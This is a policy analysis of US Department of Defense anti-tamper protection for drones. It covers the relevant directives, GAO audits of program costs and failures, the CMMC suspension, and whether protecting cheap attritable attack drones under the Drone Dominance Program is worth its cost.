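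The Department of Defense defines the consequence of compromise as the effect on US military advantage, together with the time and resources needed to regain it. The consequence would be serious if, for example, an adversary who understood a drone's software could hide his vehicles from it, and a replacement would take three years to develop. It would be much smaller if the Air Force could retrain the software in a month.

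A drone's exposure depends mainly on where it will operate. This drone will fly over hostile territory without a crew, so its exposure is high. The Defense Intelligence Agency provides country-by-country assessments of who wants a technology and who could use it. Who could use it is harder to judge than it seems, because captors can share what they capture. According to Woods, the defense industry has complained that programs get too little intelligence about threats specifically to critical program information (CPI).

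**Choosing a protection level.** The Air Force owns the drone, so it sets the requirement, following the executive agent's guidance. The level depends on how serious the consequences of a compromise would be, but the public documents do not describe what each level requires. The coating probably gets no anti-tamper protection, since Woods's process includes checking whether an item contains software or microelectronics that would benefit from it. The National Security Agency checks that the encryption is as strong as the anti-tamper protection requires, because a strong enclosure would not protect the files inside if an adversary could break their encryption.

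The program writes an anti-tamper plan in three versions (concept, initial and final) as the design matures. The plan records the critical program information (CPI), its protection level, the chosen protection techniques, how evaluators will test them and how the program will manage the keys. Starting early matters because making room for an enclosure is much easier before the engineers settle the drone's layout.

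People outside the program then examine the finished anti-tamper design and test whether it meets the requirements. They are not necessarily independent of the service, because the directive makes the head of each service responsible for these evaluations. Their report goes to the program "to support risk acceptance", as Woods puts it, and the program can fix any weakness they find or accept it.

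The Secretary of the Air Force assesses the anti-tamper plan and gives written advice on whether it is adequate. This advice goes to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next phase. For the largest programs under the Pentagon's top acquisition official, the under secretary for research and engineering approves the wider protection plan. For most others, the service's acquisition executive or a deputy approves it.

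This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, for an Air Force drone, the secretary who judges the plan also heads the service that is building the aircraft, although different offices may do the two jobs. Second, the secretary only advises the milestone decision authority, who has to weigh any anti-tamper warning against cost, schedule and performance, which Woods lists as the authority's "driving factors".

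Department of Defense rules require engineers to keep reassessing a drone's vulnerabilities after it enters service, at least whenever they modify it or update its technology. A capture can also prompt a reassessment. If an adversary has clearly learned how the software works, the program may decide that protecting the same software on the remaining drones is no longer worth the cost.

A secret stealth drone may fall under a special access program, which limits knowledge of a project to a small approved group. These programs have their own rules, which take precedence over Instruction 5200.39, and a separate Pentagon official makes sure that they apply anti-tamper protection. If the RQ-170 was in such a program, even many officials who work on anti-tamper may not know what protection it carried.

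### How a program can end up without protection

The simplest way is to find no CPI, which ends the process at the first step. That would be reasonable for a drone made of commercial parts, but a mistake if the engineers overlooked something. One of the industry complaints Woods lists is that CPI identification is often not accurate, consistent or repeatable.

A program can also find CPI and conclude that anti-tamper is not warranted, because the exposure is low or other measures are sufficient. It can later remove the CPI label if commercial technology catches up, since there is little reason to pay to protect technology that anyone can buy. But Woods noted in 2023 that Instruction 5200.39 does not make anyone responsible for removing the label or checking that it still applies.

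Neither the directive nor the two instructions gives a procedure for waiving anti-tamper protection. A program that does not meet the requirements would more likely rely on risk acceptance, in which an official acknowledges the remaining weakness and lets the program proceed. The individual services do allow waivers of some of their own rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022), a supplement to Instruction 5000.83, requires protection plans even for demonstrations and prototypes, but a designated authority can waive this requirement.

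The directive expressly covers urgent operational needs programs, which rush equipment to troops in a current conflict. Instruction 5000.83 lets engineers adjust the content, timing and scope of protection to suit the urgency, but they must tell operators about the operational risks when the system enters service. An urgently needed drone could therefore reach the front with a short plan and light protection and still comply with the policy.

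### Why exports get a separate check

The directive covers government arms sales, direct commercial sales, transfers of surplus equipment and joint programs with other countries. Before any system with CPI leaves the United States, the Secretary of the Air Force has to confirm that it meets the anti-tamper requirements, working with the Pentagon's policy office and the service concerned.

One reason for this extra check is that foreigners have more opportunity to examine an exported drone. It is in foreign hands from the day of delivery, and the buyer's technicians can spend years with it in a well-equipped workshop, whereas a drone in American service reaches a foreign laboratory only if something goes wrong. Even if the buyer is a close ally, a spy or a later government could give others access. Protection that was adequate for American use may therefore be too weak for export.

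The milestone decision authority approves a weapon for US forces, but selling it abroad is a foreign policy decision made by other officials. When another country asks to buy a system, reviewers from the Pentagon, the State Department or the Commerce Department can attach conditions and identify critical program information (CPI) that the original program did not list, according to Woods. A drone that needed no anti-tamper protection for US use could therefore need it before it can be sold abroad.

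Adding anti-tamper protection later is expensive, so a program can make exportability a formal requirement from the start. The protection also benefits the buyer, because the US can sell a sealed component that it would otherwise refuse to sell. If a buyer opens the component, the US may respond diplomatically as well as technically. The directive makes the policy office responsible for adjusting US policy abroad when the Air Force identifies tampering.

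### One technology on several weapons

Suppose an adversary would need four years to break the software protection on an Air Force reconnaissance drone, but the Navy puts the same software on a cheaper drone whose protection would take six months to break. An adversary who captures both will work on the Navy's drone, so the Air Force's stronger protection adds almost nothing. The Air Force program manager may never have heard of the Navy's project.

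The Pentagon tries to give similar critical program information (CPI) a consistent level of protection wherever it appears, an approach it calls horizontal protection. Each service enters its CPI in the Acquisition Security Database, so that engineers on a new program can see how others have protected the same technology. The Air Force, as executive agent, compares anti-tamper plans from across the department and alerts the milestone decision authority to conflicts.

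The Department of Defense wants protection to be consistent but also to reflect each system's exposure, so it need not be identical across systems. The same software can have lighter protection on a simulator at a guarded base than on a drone, as long as an adversary is unlikely to reach the simulator.

The comparison works only if programs recognise the same technology as critical and record it. If the Navy's engineers conclude that their drone has no CPI, the Air Force may have nothing in the database to compare. Woods counted more than 100 Pentagon and service documents that use the term CPI, and they define it in several ways, so two programs could each follow their own rules and still disagree about the same software. The industry association told the Pentagon that inconsistent policy and training were undermining horizontal protection.

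### Directive 3000.09 and loss of control

Armed drones with autonomous functions are also subject to Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to reduce the risk of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and to guard against unauthorized people taking control of a weapon or interfering with it. It calls for safeguards, including anti-tamper mechanisms, in proportion to the possible consequences. The directive was still in force in August 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Directives* listed the version of 25 January 2023 with no later changes.

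Directive 3000.09 can give a program a reason to protect a drone that has no CPI. If an armed drone is built entirely from commercial parts, a captor would learn little from it that he could not learn by buying the parts, so Directive 5200.47E might not require any protection. But if he could load new targets and launch it, he would control an American weapon, which Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent.

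Directive 3000.09 helps less when the captor only wants information, because someone who copies the targeting software from a wreck and studies it has not taken control of a weapon. Protection against that depends mainly on whether the program identified the software as CPI and decided that anti-tamper was warranted. The directive does not cover unarmed surveillance drones such as the RQ-170.

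## Does this protection get less investment than flight performance?

Anti-tamper protection almost certainly gets less total spending than flight performance. Engines, airframes and flight tests would cost more even in a program that protected its technology very well. A more useful question is whether each gets what it needs. To judge that, we would want to know how much money and how many engineers programs for a range of drones assigned to protection and to flight performance. We would also want to compare the hours specialists spent attacking the hardware with the hours of flight testing, and how often officials waived protection requirements with how often they waived requirements for range or endurance.

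No public dataset contains these figures, and the Pentagon may not have them either. The best evidence comes from two old audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. In the earlier audit, *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), program officials said anti-tamper costs were hard to isolate because they overlapped with research and production costs. The Pentagon had not systematically collected cost data across programs. In 2001 it tried to find out which weapons had any protection, but some programs didn't respond and nobody checked the answers from the rest.

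### The 2004 audit

In 2003 GAO contacted 17 weapons programs and studied six of them in depth. Twelve of the 17 reported having "critical technologies", the term then used for what anti-tamper protects. The Air Force, as executive agent for anti-tamper, had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year for policy and research projects. Each service also had an anti-tamper contact, who had other duties as well.

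The $8 million was only the central budget. Programs paid for their own protection, and most received no separate money for it. The table shows what five of them told GAO.

| Program | Cost of protection | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a new receiver unit | $31 million, adding 10 percent to total unit cost | Officials feared that the largest buyer could not afford the planned number |
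| Program short of money | $56 million, adding 10 percent to the budget | The manager was waiting for separate funding before trying to apply any protection |
| Program that changed its contract | $12.5 million, after a contractor's estimate of $35 million; perhaps $3,372 per unit later | Protection contributed to a six-month delay |
| Program considering exports | $87 million for two technologies, half of it for testing | The work could take five years and would go ahead only if the US approved exports |
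| International program | The contractor had not finished its estimate | The wait had already caused a 60-day delay |

An extra 10 percent per unit is a lot for a program manager to find, because a service with a fixed budget could then buy about 9 percent fewer units. The $87 million estimate, for just two technologies on one weapon, was more than ten times the executive agent's annual budget. It also suggests that thorough testing is expensive, although GAO did not compare it with the cost of testing the weapon's performance.

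The $12.5 million contract is harder to interpret. The program office brought the cost down from $35 million by rejecting some of the techniques the contractor proposed. GAO does not report whether those techniques were unnecessary or too expensive. Contractors can also profit from proposing more work, so the $35 million is not a reliable measure of what the weapon needed.

Some protection stopped weapons from working. In one program, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the teams building the rest of the system, and nobody discovered the resulting problems until just before production. Because the coating caused malfunctions, the program obtained a temporary waiver to run an early development test without it. Another program tried a generic coating that also caused malfunctions. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components.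 The program's contractor then developed techniques that worked.

A third program needed a technique for protecting miniature components. Researchers had expected to finish it in 2002 but later estimated 2006, and officials were unsure that it would suit their system even then. Until the technique was ready, American personnel would keep the equipment in a locked room whenever it was abroad. A locked room may be adequate at an allied base, but it would not protect a drone that came down in hostile territory.

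A waiver for one early test is a sensible way to avoid delaying a program while engineers fix a coating. Another program received a broader waiver. It had just won approval to begin development when the Pentagon introduced its anti-tamper policy in 1999, but its officials thought it was already too late to add protection. They planned to add it only if the US approved the weapon for export. GAO describes no program that gave up a performance requirement to add protection, but its auditors were not comparing the two.

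The manager of one weapon program told GAO that the weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technologies were classified. The manager had misunderstood the policy, which covered unclassified technology too. The program office estimated that the military had lost 30 of these systems during operations, and the Pentagon had reported that adversaries were trying to reverse-engineer the technology. The losses might have supported a different argument for giving up on protection, since an adversary could already have learned what he wanted.

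Other managers were too cautious. One listed 400 critical technologies on a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another treated an entire system as one critical technology until the agency advised dividing it up and protecting about 15 parts. By contrast, two managers claimed to have no critical technologies, and the committee that oversees stealth exports told them to reconsider. The audit is therefore evidence that managers both overestimated and underestimated what needed protection, and some programs would have wasted money if nobody had corrected them.

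### The 2008 follow-up

For the follow-up, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), auditors interviewed officials from 14 program offices. Half of the programs were considering or using anti-tamper protection, and the other half were not on the Pentagon's lists of such programs. The executive agent now had four staff. It had produced a guidebook, a website and an online course, and paid Sandia National Laboratories to study how well different techniques worked. All five recommendations from 2004 were still open, although the Pentagon had carried out parts of them.

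Program managers still had trouble deciding how much protection was enough. GAO spoke to five programs with experience of choosing protection, and four had this problem. One program received conflicting intelligence assessments. In 2006 the Defense Intelligence Agency group that produces such assessments completed none for about six months, and one program waited six to nine months for its own. Misjudging the threat could leave technology exposed or lead a program to pay for protection that the weapon did not need.

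The Navy was building a database to show which technologies each service considered critical. The Army contributed to it. The Air Force managed anti-tamper for the whole Defense Department but did not contribute, because some of its commands had not agreed to take part. GAO also heard of two similar systems in different services. One program had a list of critical information to protect, while the other had none and so had no plans for anti-tamper protection.

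Some officials said that reviewers did not always ask about anti-tamper protection when deciding whether a program could move to its next phase. This is probably the most revealing detail in either audit for the comparison with flight performance, because reviewers would almost certainly ask how far a new drone can fly.

GAO made two new recommendations in 2008. The Pentagon agreed to give managers better tools, but refused to have the under secretary for acquisition issue department-wide direction on how to apply the policy and define its main terms. It said the under secretary for intelligence was already updating the relevant policy. GAO replied that programs had lacked proper direction since 1999 and should not have to wait any longer.

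The refusal was about who should write the rules and when, not about anti-tamper itself. In its reply, the Pentagon proposed requiring "appropriate anti-tamper" for critical technology unless a program's decision authority waived it in writing. That was stricter than the directive in force since 2015, which calls for anti-tamper "when warranted".

### How much the audits can show

GAO did not name the programs because of concerns about classified information, and it identified none of them as drones. The weapon with 30 losses could have been a drone, a missile or something else. GAO chose the programs deliberately in both audits, so we cannot treat the results as averages for all American weapons. Most programs in the 2004 sample were ones the Pentagon had identified as having anti-tamper experience. GAO also considered how exposed each weapon was when it chose the six for closer study. Programs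 that had ignored the policy were probably underrepresented.

GAO also did not evaluate whether the protection was sufficient, as it stated in 2008. A program could have spent an extra 10 percent and still had weak protection, or spent very little and protected the few parts that mattered.

The audits are also old. The auditors finished their interviews years before Iran captured the RQ-170 and before the Pentagon issued its current directive. The audits are good evidence that program managers in the 2000s treated anti-tamper as an extra requirement that competed with cost and schedule, but they are only suggestive about more recent programs.

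### What changed after 2008

GAO eventually closed all seven recommendations. It counted three of the five from 2004 as implemented because the Pentagon, in a July 2008 instruction, told various offices to create a database, train staff and identify critical information early. The instruction shows that the Pentagon assigned the work, but not how well anyone did it. GAO also counted the disputed 2008 recommendation as implemented, although it recorded that the Pentagon was still writing the promised manual and expected to finish it in October 2013.

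The two recommendations that the Pentagon never carried out are the most relevant here. One was to keep monitoring whether its generic anti-tamper techniques were useful, but the Pentagon paid for a single study and did not repeat it. The other was to assess whether anti-tamper had enough staff and money. The Pentagon produced no such analysis and told GAO that it monitored funding through its normal budget process.

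GAO does not seem to have published a third audit of anti-tamper, but it closely follows the cost and schedule of major weapons in a yearly review. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, including the MQ-4C Triton, the type of naval drone that the US lost in the war with Iran. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its most expensive weapons. GAO criticises the department for delays and calculates that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability.

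Comparing this $2.4 trillion with the $8 million from 2004 would be misleading, because the first figure covers developing and buying whole weapons over many years, while the second covered one year of central policy and research. Even a current budget for the executive agent would leave out what each program spends on its own coatings, enclosures and tests.

### A known weakness in the Predator

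In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been intercepting live video from American Predator drones, which sent it without encryption. The militants used software sold online for about $26, and American forces found recordings on captured laptops. US officials had known about this weakness since the Bosnian conflict in the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. There was no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone.

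The militants never had to touch a Predator, so this was a failure of communications security rather than anti-tamper protection. But it involved a similar choice between protection and performance. Commanders saw every day how useful the video was, but nobody could tell when an enemy was watching it. The Pentagon kept flying the drones with a weakness it had known about for more than a decade.

The original decision not to encrypt the video may have been reasonable. With encryption, every unit that wants to watch the video needs a compatible receiver and the right key. In the 1990s few opponents could have intercepted the signal, and most video loses its value within hours. The mistake was to keep relying on that judgement after cheap software had made interception easy. Anti-tamper decisions can also become outdated, since a chip that is secure when a drone enters service may not be secure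 ten years later.

### The suspension of contractor assessments

A more recent case concerns the companies that build American weapons, because an adversary who steals a drone's technical drawings from a supplier has less need to capture the drone. In 2020 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program to check whether contractors protect such sensitive information. The program took effect in November 2025, and its first phase relied on companies assessing themselves. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to pass an outside audit.

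On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase. In its announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Contractors must still follow the same security rules, which the Pentagon will enforce during the suspension through self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the decision reduced red tape, not cybersecurity, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines*.

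There were strong practical reasons for the suspension. Davies said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). At the same briefing, officials estimated that more than 100,000 businesses still needed an outside assessment and that only about 100 assessors were available, which is about 1,000 businesses per assessor. Not all of those businesses needed a certificate by November, but some suppliers had already told Reuters that long waits and high costs were making them reconsider defense work, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026).

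It is less clear how much money the suspension saves. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports government estimates that certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside audit and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two figures are comparable, most of the cost remains without the outside audit. Small firms also complain about how much information they have to protect. The head of a five-person company told Congress that he had received a quote of almost $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pass it and fix any problems. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he asks the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more precisely without lowering the standard.

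Critics object that the Pentagon has removed an independent check. A commentary summarised by Defense Tech and Acquisition calls the suspension a "transfer of risk" to the people who sign the self-assessments. A recent settlement shows why that check could matter. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the aerospace company ILC Dover and a related firm agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements between 2018 and 2024, partly by submitting inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data. The case also shows that companies can face large penalties for overstating their security even without outside audits.

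The suspension does not seem to have caused a collapse in security spending. In a Redspin survey, about 78 percent of contractors were still working toward certification or already had it. Between 75 and 84 percent, depending on the type of spending, reported no change in their cybersecurity budgets, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin carries out these assessments and benefits when companies value certification, so its figures deserve some caution. The pause was still in force on 18 November.

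In this case, officials openly chose faster production over independent security checks. They kept the security rules and gave their reasons for the choice. Anti-tamper decisions involve a similar choice, but the public rarely learns what officials decided or why. The case is not evidence of how much the Pentagon spends on protecting drones.

### Do managers have reason to favour visible results?

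A program manager gets into trouble quickly if a drone is late, over budget or unable to reach its target. If the drone's anti-tamper protection is weak, nobody may find out until an enemy captures one, and by then the manager has probably moved to another job. A manager who wants a successful career could therefore spend as little as possible on anti-tamper without deciding that it is unimportant.

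Much of what GAO found fits this explanation. Most programs had to find the money in their own budgets, one was waiting for someone else to pay, and reviewers sometimes forgot to ask about protection. Two programs planned to protect their weapons only if they won approval to export them, and a third was adding protection as a condition of export. Officials outside the program can block an export sale until the protection is adequate. But exported weapons are more exposed to tampering, so a manager who considered only that risk might have made the same choice.

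GAO's 2026 assessment found that 18 of 40 programs entered the Pentagon's rapid development route between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies, which GAO warns delays the delivery of useful weapons. These programs accepted a risk of delay to gain new capabilities. By contrast, the program in the 2004 audit relied on locked rooms while the protection it needed for its miniature components was still immature. One example from another period cannot establish a pattern, but it is what we would expect if managers were more willing to take risks for performance than for protection.

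Incentives do not explain everything. One program accepted a 10 percent rise in its unit cost, and the manager who listed 400 critical technologies was not trying to avoid the work. The manager in the case of the 30 lost systems had misunderstood the policy. Better incentives might have encouraged him to check, but clearer guidance would have solved the problem more directly.

### Is protection simply worth less?

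Officials may also spend less on anti-tamper because they have correctly judged that it achieves less. At best it slows down a determined laboratory. It can also make a weapon more expensive, delay its delivery or stop it from working. A well-protected drone that arrives next year doesn't help troops who need one this year. Spending less makes most sense for cheap drones that commanders expect to lose, and for technology that will soon be out of date.

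GAO accepted part of this argument. It agreed that the Pentagon could not protect every technology and warned that managers who overestimated the threat would buy more protection than they needed. The contractor's $35 million proposal may well have included techniques that were not worth the money. Iran has had the RQ-170 since 2011, and there is no public sign that it has used the drone to develop a countermeasure, although it might be keeping one secret.

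But a sound judgement requires some idea of what protection costs and what it would prevent. The managers GAO interviewed in 2007 had no tool for estimating the cost of anti-tamper protection and no model for comparing the strength of different techniques. The intelligence they received was sometimes late or contradictory. They were mostly guessing how much protection they needed, though some may still have chosen the right amount.

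This explanation therefore works better for particular decisions than for the system as a whole. A manager could be right to leave a coating off a weapon if it makes the weapon malfunction. The Pentagon's failure to check whether its anti-tamper office had enough staff and money is harder to defend, because the analysis would have cost very little compared with the weapons involved and could have confirmed that officials were right to spend so little.

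### Does secrecy hide the spending?

The Pentagon usually classifies the techniques that protect a particular weapon. According to GAO, programs record their anti-tamper decisions in a classified annex, and in some cases only a small approved group can see the details. Spending on stealth drones may be hidden even more thoroughly. The public record would look the same even if the RQ-170 had excellent, expensive protection.

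Secrecy explains why outsiders cannot calculate the total. It could also make estimates based on public programs too low, since the most sensitive weapons probably have both the strongest protection and the most secret budgets.

Secrecy explains at most some of the problems that GAO found. The executive agent did not fully know which programs had identified critical technologies or applied protection, possibly in part because a few programs kept information even from the agent. Other problems were not due to secrecy. A manager believed that unclassified technology needed no protection, and a coating failed because two teams had not talked to each other. Secrecy also sometimes made good protection harder. The Missile Defense Agency, for example, kept its information out of the Navy's database partly because the information was too highly classified.

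Incentives and poor information explain the record for ordinary weapons in the 2000s better than hidden spending does. We cannot rule out large hidden protection budgets for the most secret drones, and nobody outside those programs can say whether the drones are well protected.

### Less or too little?

Spending less on protection is not necessarily a mistake, because protection reduces the number of drones a fixed budget can buy. Suppose the Air Force has $2 billion to buy drones that cost $20 million each without anti-tamper protection. It can buy 100 unprotected drones. If protection adds 10 percent to the price, it can buy about 91, so the protection costs the equivalent of nine unprotected drones, or $180 million.

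Now suppose that the Air Force would have to spend $1 billion on a redesign if an enemy captured a drone and extracted its secrets, and that protection would cut the chance of extraction after capture from 100 percent to 50 percent. If the enemy has a 50 percent chance of capturing a drone in good condition, protection saves $250 million on average and is worth buying. If the chance of capture is only 20 percent, protection saves $100 million on average, and the Air Force should buy the extra drones instead. The Air Force would spend far less on protection than on flight performance in both cases, but leaving protection out would be a mistake only in the first.

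To judge whether it spends enough on protection, the Air Force would need to know how likely capture is, how long the protection would last and how much harm a compromise would do. It can estimate the first from its own losses. The other two are much harder to estimate because they depend on what an enemy's laboratory can do and whether the enemy reveals its success. GAO's figures cover only the cost of protection, so they cannot show that the Pentagon spends too little, but they do show that many of the people making these decisions in the 2000s lacked the information to tell.

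## Is it worth protecting a drone that is built to be lost?

A one-way attack drone explodes when it reaches its target, so the US loses every one it uses. The Pentagon calls a drone attritable if it is cheap enough for commanders to accept its loss. Under the Drone Dominance Program, launched in December 2025, the Pentagon plans to spend about $1.1 billion on small attack drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Most should blow up, but if an enemy jams one or its warhead fails, it may land nearly whole, with the same software as thousands of others.

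### The case for leaving it unprotected

The US could hope that no enemy would ever get an RQ-170 intact. But if soldiers launch tens of thousands of small drones, an enemy will almost certainly find some in good condition. An enemy with that many drones can make a mistake on one and try again on another, so protection that relies on such mistakes loses much of its value.

The captor also learns little from most of the parts, because he can buy similar ones. A small attack drone is largely a frame, motors, batteries, a camera and a radio. A wreck might show him which motor the Americans chose, but it would hardly help him build a better one.

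The designs also age quickly. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes a 45-day cycle in which battlefield feedback changes what a drone has to do, so a countermeasure the enemy develops by studying a wreck may soon be out of date. But a new version does not always fix the weakness the enemy found.

Protection also uses money that could buy more drones. Against an air defence that can stop only a limited number at once, going without those extra drones could matter more than anything the enemy would learn from a wreck.

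Protection can also cost a lot compared with the drone itself. One program in GAO's 2004 audit estimated that protection might cost $3,372 per unit. The Drone Dominance Program originally planned for the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 (Lopez, 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). The Department of War has since given a final target of about $3,000. The table compares the 2004 estimate with these and other drone prices.

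| Drone | Price | $3,372 as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, first phase | $5,000 | 67% |
| Drone Dominance, second phase, long range | $4,500 | 75% |
| Drone Dominance, second phase, close quarters | $3,500 | 96% |
| Drone Dominance, later target | $3,000 | 112% |
| Drone Dominance, original final price | $2,300 | 147% |
| LUCAS | $35,000 | 10% |
| MQ-9 Reaper | $16 million | 0.02% |

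These percentages give only a sense of scale. GAO did not name the weapon, the estimate is more than 20 years old, and a company building small drones would look for a much simpler form of protection. But a technique that adds almost nothing to the price of a Reaper could double the price of a small attack drone.

### When protection pays

Protection is worth buying when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

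F + cN < p × r × L

On the left, F is the one-off cost of designing and testing the protection, c is the cost of adding it to each drone, and N is the number of drones. On the right, p is the chance that an enemy gets a usable specimen, r is how much the protection lowers the enemy's chance of extracting something useful from it in time, and L is what the US loses if the enemy succeeds.

For a small attack drone, p is close to 1, so the decision depends mainly on r and L. L depends on how many other drones have the same weakness and how long they will stay in use, and has little to do with the price of the captured drone.

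Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, a California startup. Neros did well in both parts of the competition with one design, the Archer AI. Once an operator chooses a target, the drone can fly itself there, even if jamming cuts the radio link. At the program's fixed prices, the order costs about $55 million without warheads, or roughly $4,000 per drone.

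Suppose an enemy learns from the wreck of one $4,000 drone how to confuse its guidance, while the US still has 10,000 unused drones of the same type. If one in five of those then misses a target it would have hit, the US wastes 2,000 drones, worth about $8 million. The loss could be higher, since soldiers may die when an attack fails.

Protection at $3,372 per drone would cost $47 million for the whole order, which on these figures is more than it would save even if it worked perfectly. A $100 security chip in each drone would cost $1.4 million in total. Leaving aside the cost of designing it in, the chip would pay for itself if it had more than a 17.5 percent chance of stopping an enemy who would otherwise be sure to succeed.

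Fast updates can replace some of this protection. If Neros corrected the guidance after soldiers had used only 2,000 of the remaining drones, the US would waste 400 of them, worth $1.6 million. The chip would then need to stop the enemy almost 90 percent of the time to be worth buying. But Neros can correct the weakness only if someone notices it. Soldiers could blame a rise in missed targets on bad weather or poor piloting, especially if the enemy uses the countermeasure sparingly.

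### The July 2025 memorandum

In a memorandum of 10 July 2025, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed services to treat drones of up to about 55 pounds as consumable goods. "Small UAS [unmanned aircraft systems] resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes," he wrote. He also let colonels and officers of equivalent rank buy and test the drones, and exempted the drones, with few exceptions, from the usual airworthiness rules.

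The memorandum contains nothing about capture or anti-tamper protection. Its security measures mostly deal with Chinese and other foreign components and with keeping the drones off Pentagon networks. Hegseth also wanted contracting officers and program executives rated on "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness". An official who expects to be rated this way has little reason to search a design for critical program information (CPI), because finding any would add work and might delay delivery.

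But the memorandum did not cancel the anti-tamper directive. Hegseth withdrew two earlier memorandums about buying drones and told the services to remove their own excessive rules. A small-drone program that identifies CPI still has to consider anti-tamper protection.

Hegseth's approach also reduces the harm a capture can do. He called for software updates within hours, after an automated security check, and for nightly retraining of AI models on new data. Services that develop drones must set up teams to work out how to defeat drones. If those teams take apart American drones, they could find some weaknesses before an enemy does.

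### What the Drone Dominance Program tests

Companies competed in the program's second phase under the rules in the April 2026 *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program*, issued through S2MARTS, a Pentagon contracting arrangement.

To pass the first test, a drone had to fly safely, carry a training warhead, have a working control link and meet rules about where its parts came from. A long-range drone also had to fly at least 10 kilometres. A close-quarters drone had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room despite electronic interference.

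The best companies then had to deliver 120 drones on time for the final event, Gauntlet II, held in Colorado in August. Soldiers flew the drones, sometimes at night and sometimes against counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Judges considered performance, feedback from the soldiers, and each company's production and supply chain. The performance criteria included strike accuracy, speed of deployment and how much mental effort it took to operate the drone.

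The request's security section mainly covers companies and their suppliers. It bans certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, applies export controls and requires companies to protect sensitive information on their own computers. Nothing in the request's 18 pages requires the drone to resist tampering, encrypt its data or erase that data after the drone is lost.

Capture resistance was therefore not an announced criterion, but the government does not publish its scoring method, so some judges may still have considered it. Companies also had to meet a separate schedule of supply-chain rules. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* explains that these cover thirteen groups of components, with rules on where companies make circuit boards and where they store the source code for firmware, the software built into components. From February 2027 they will also restrict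 which countries can supply encryption modules for secure radios, but that restriction does not require every drone to encrypt what it stores.

Other checks could improve capture resistance indirectly, because a captor could use some of the same flaws that an assessor might find, such as an unlocked maintenance port. Drones on the Pentagon's Blue List, a separate register of models approved for military use, go through a hardware teardown and a review of their passwords and firmware. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that these reviews find about ten vulnerabilities per model. The security company SpiderOak announced in *Blue UAS Recognized Assessor to deliver supply chain and cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the Army had hired it to assess drones from several companies in the program. However, SpiderOak sells these assessments, and its announcement gives no results.

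The fixed prices give companies another reason to leave protection out. A company that adds a $100 security chip to a close-quarters drone still receives $3,500 for the drone, so the chip reduces the company's profit. The request lists no extra points for the chip, whereas better target recognition could help the company win a larger order.

The program does accept extra costs to keep out Chinese parts. According to LB.ua (2026), non-Chinese components cost more because manufacturers make them in small numbers, and the program guarantees demand to change this. Program officials acknowledged that a spool of optical fibre, which some drones use as a jam-proof control link, can cost $100 or $1,000 depending on the country it comes from. The Pentagon is evidently willing to pay for some kinds of security on cheap drones, but it has not asked companies in this competition to compete on capture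 resistance.

ExecutiveGov describes a stricter policy for drones bought with federal funds, which includes encryption of stored data and a remote lock or wipe function. Even if that policy covers military attack drones, a remote wipe would not help once jamming had cut the link, though encryption still might.

The program's third phase has its own request, which closed to applicants on 13 October 2026, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*. We can't infer what the Pentagon will require later from the lack of a capture requirement in the second phase.

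### Valuable software on a cheap airframe

A drone's price mostly reflects its materials and assembly. Its software may have taken years to develop, but copying it onto another drone costs almost nothing. A $3,500 drone can therefore carry software that cost millions, and an enemy who recovers the drone intact gets a complete copy.

A captured drone's navigation software, for example, could reveal its weaknesses. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes small drones that navigate without satellite signals by recognising landmarks. An enemy who understood the method might learn when it fails, such as after snow or over featureless fields, and place his defences accordingly. Targeting software could reveal similar weaknesses, and it may contain an AI model that the enemy can copy.

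Swarm software could reveal even more. The second-phase request expressed interest in drones that cooperate with each other and that one person can control as a group. Suppose such a group assigns three drones to every vehicle that looks like a rocket launcher. An enemy who found this rule in a wreck could build cheap decoys and draw off three drones with each one. He might work out the rule by watching enough attacks, but he would learn it sooner from the code.

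If every drone in a unit uses the same radio key, a captor who extracts it from one could watch the others' video or, in the worst case, send them commands. Changing the design every 45 days would be too slow to prevent this, because the captor could use the key the same day.

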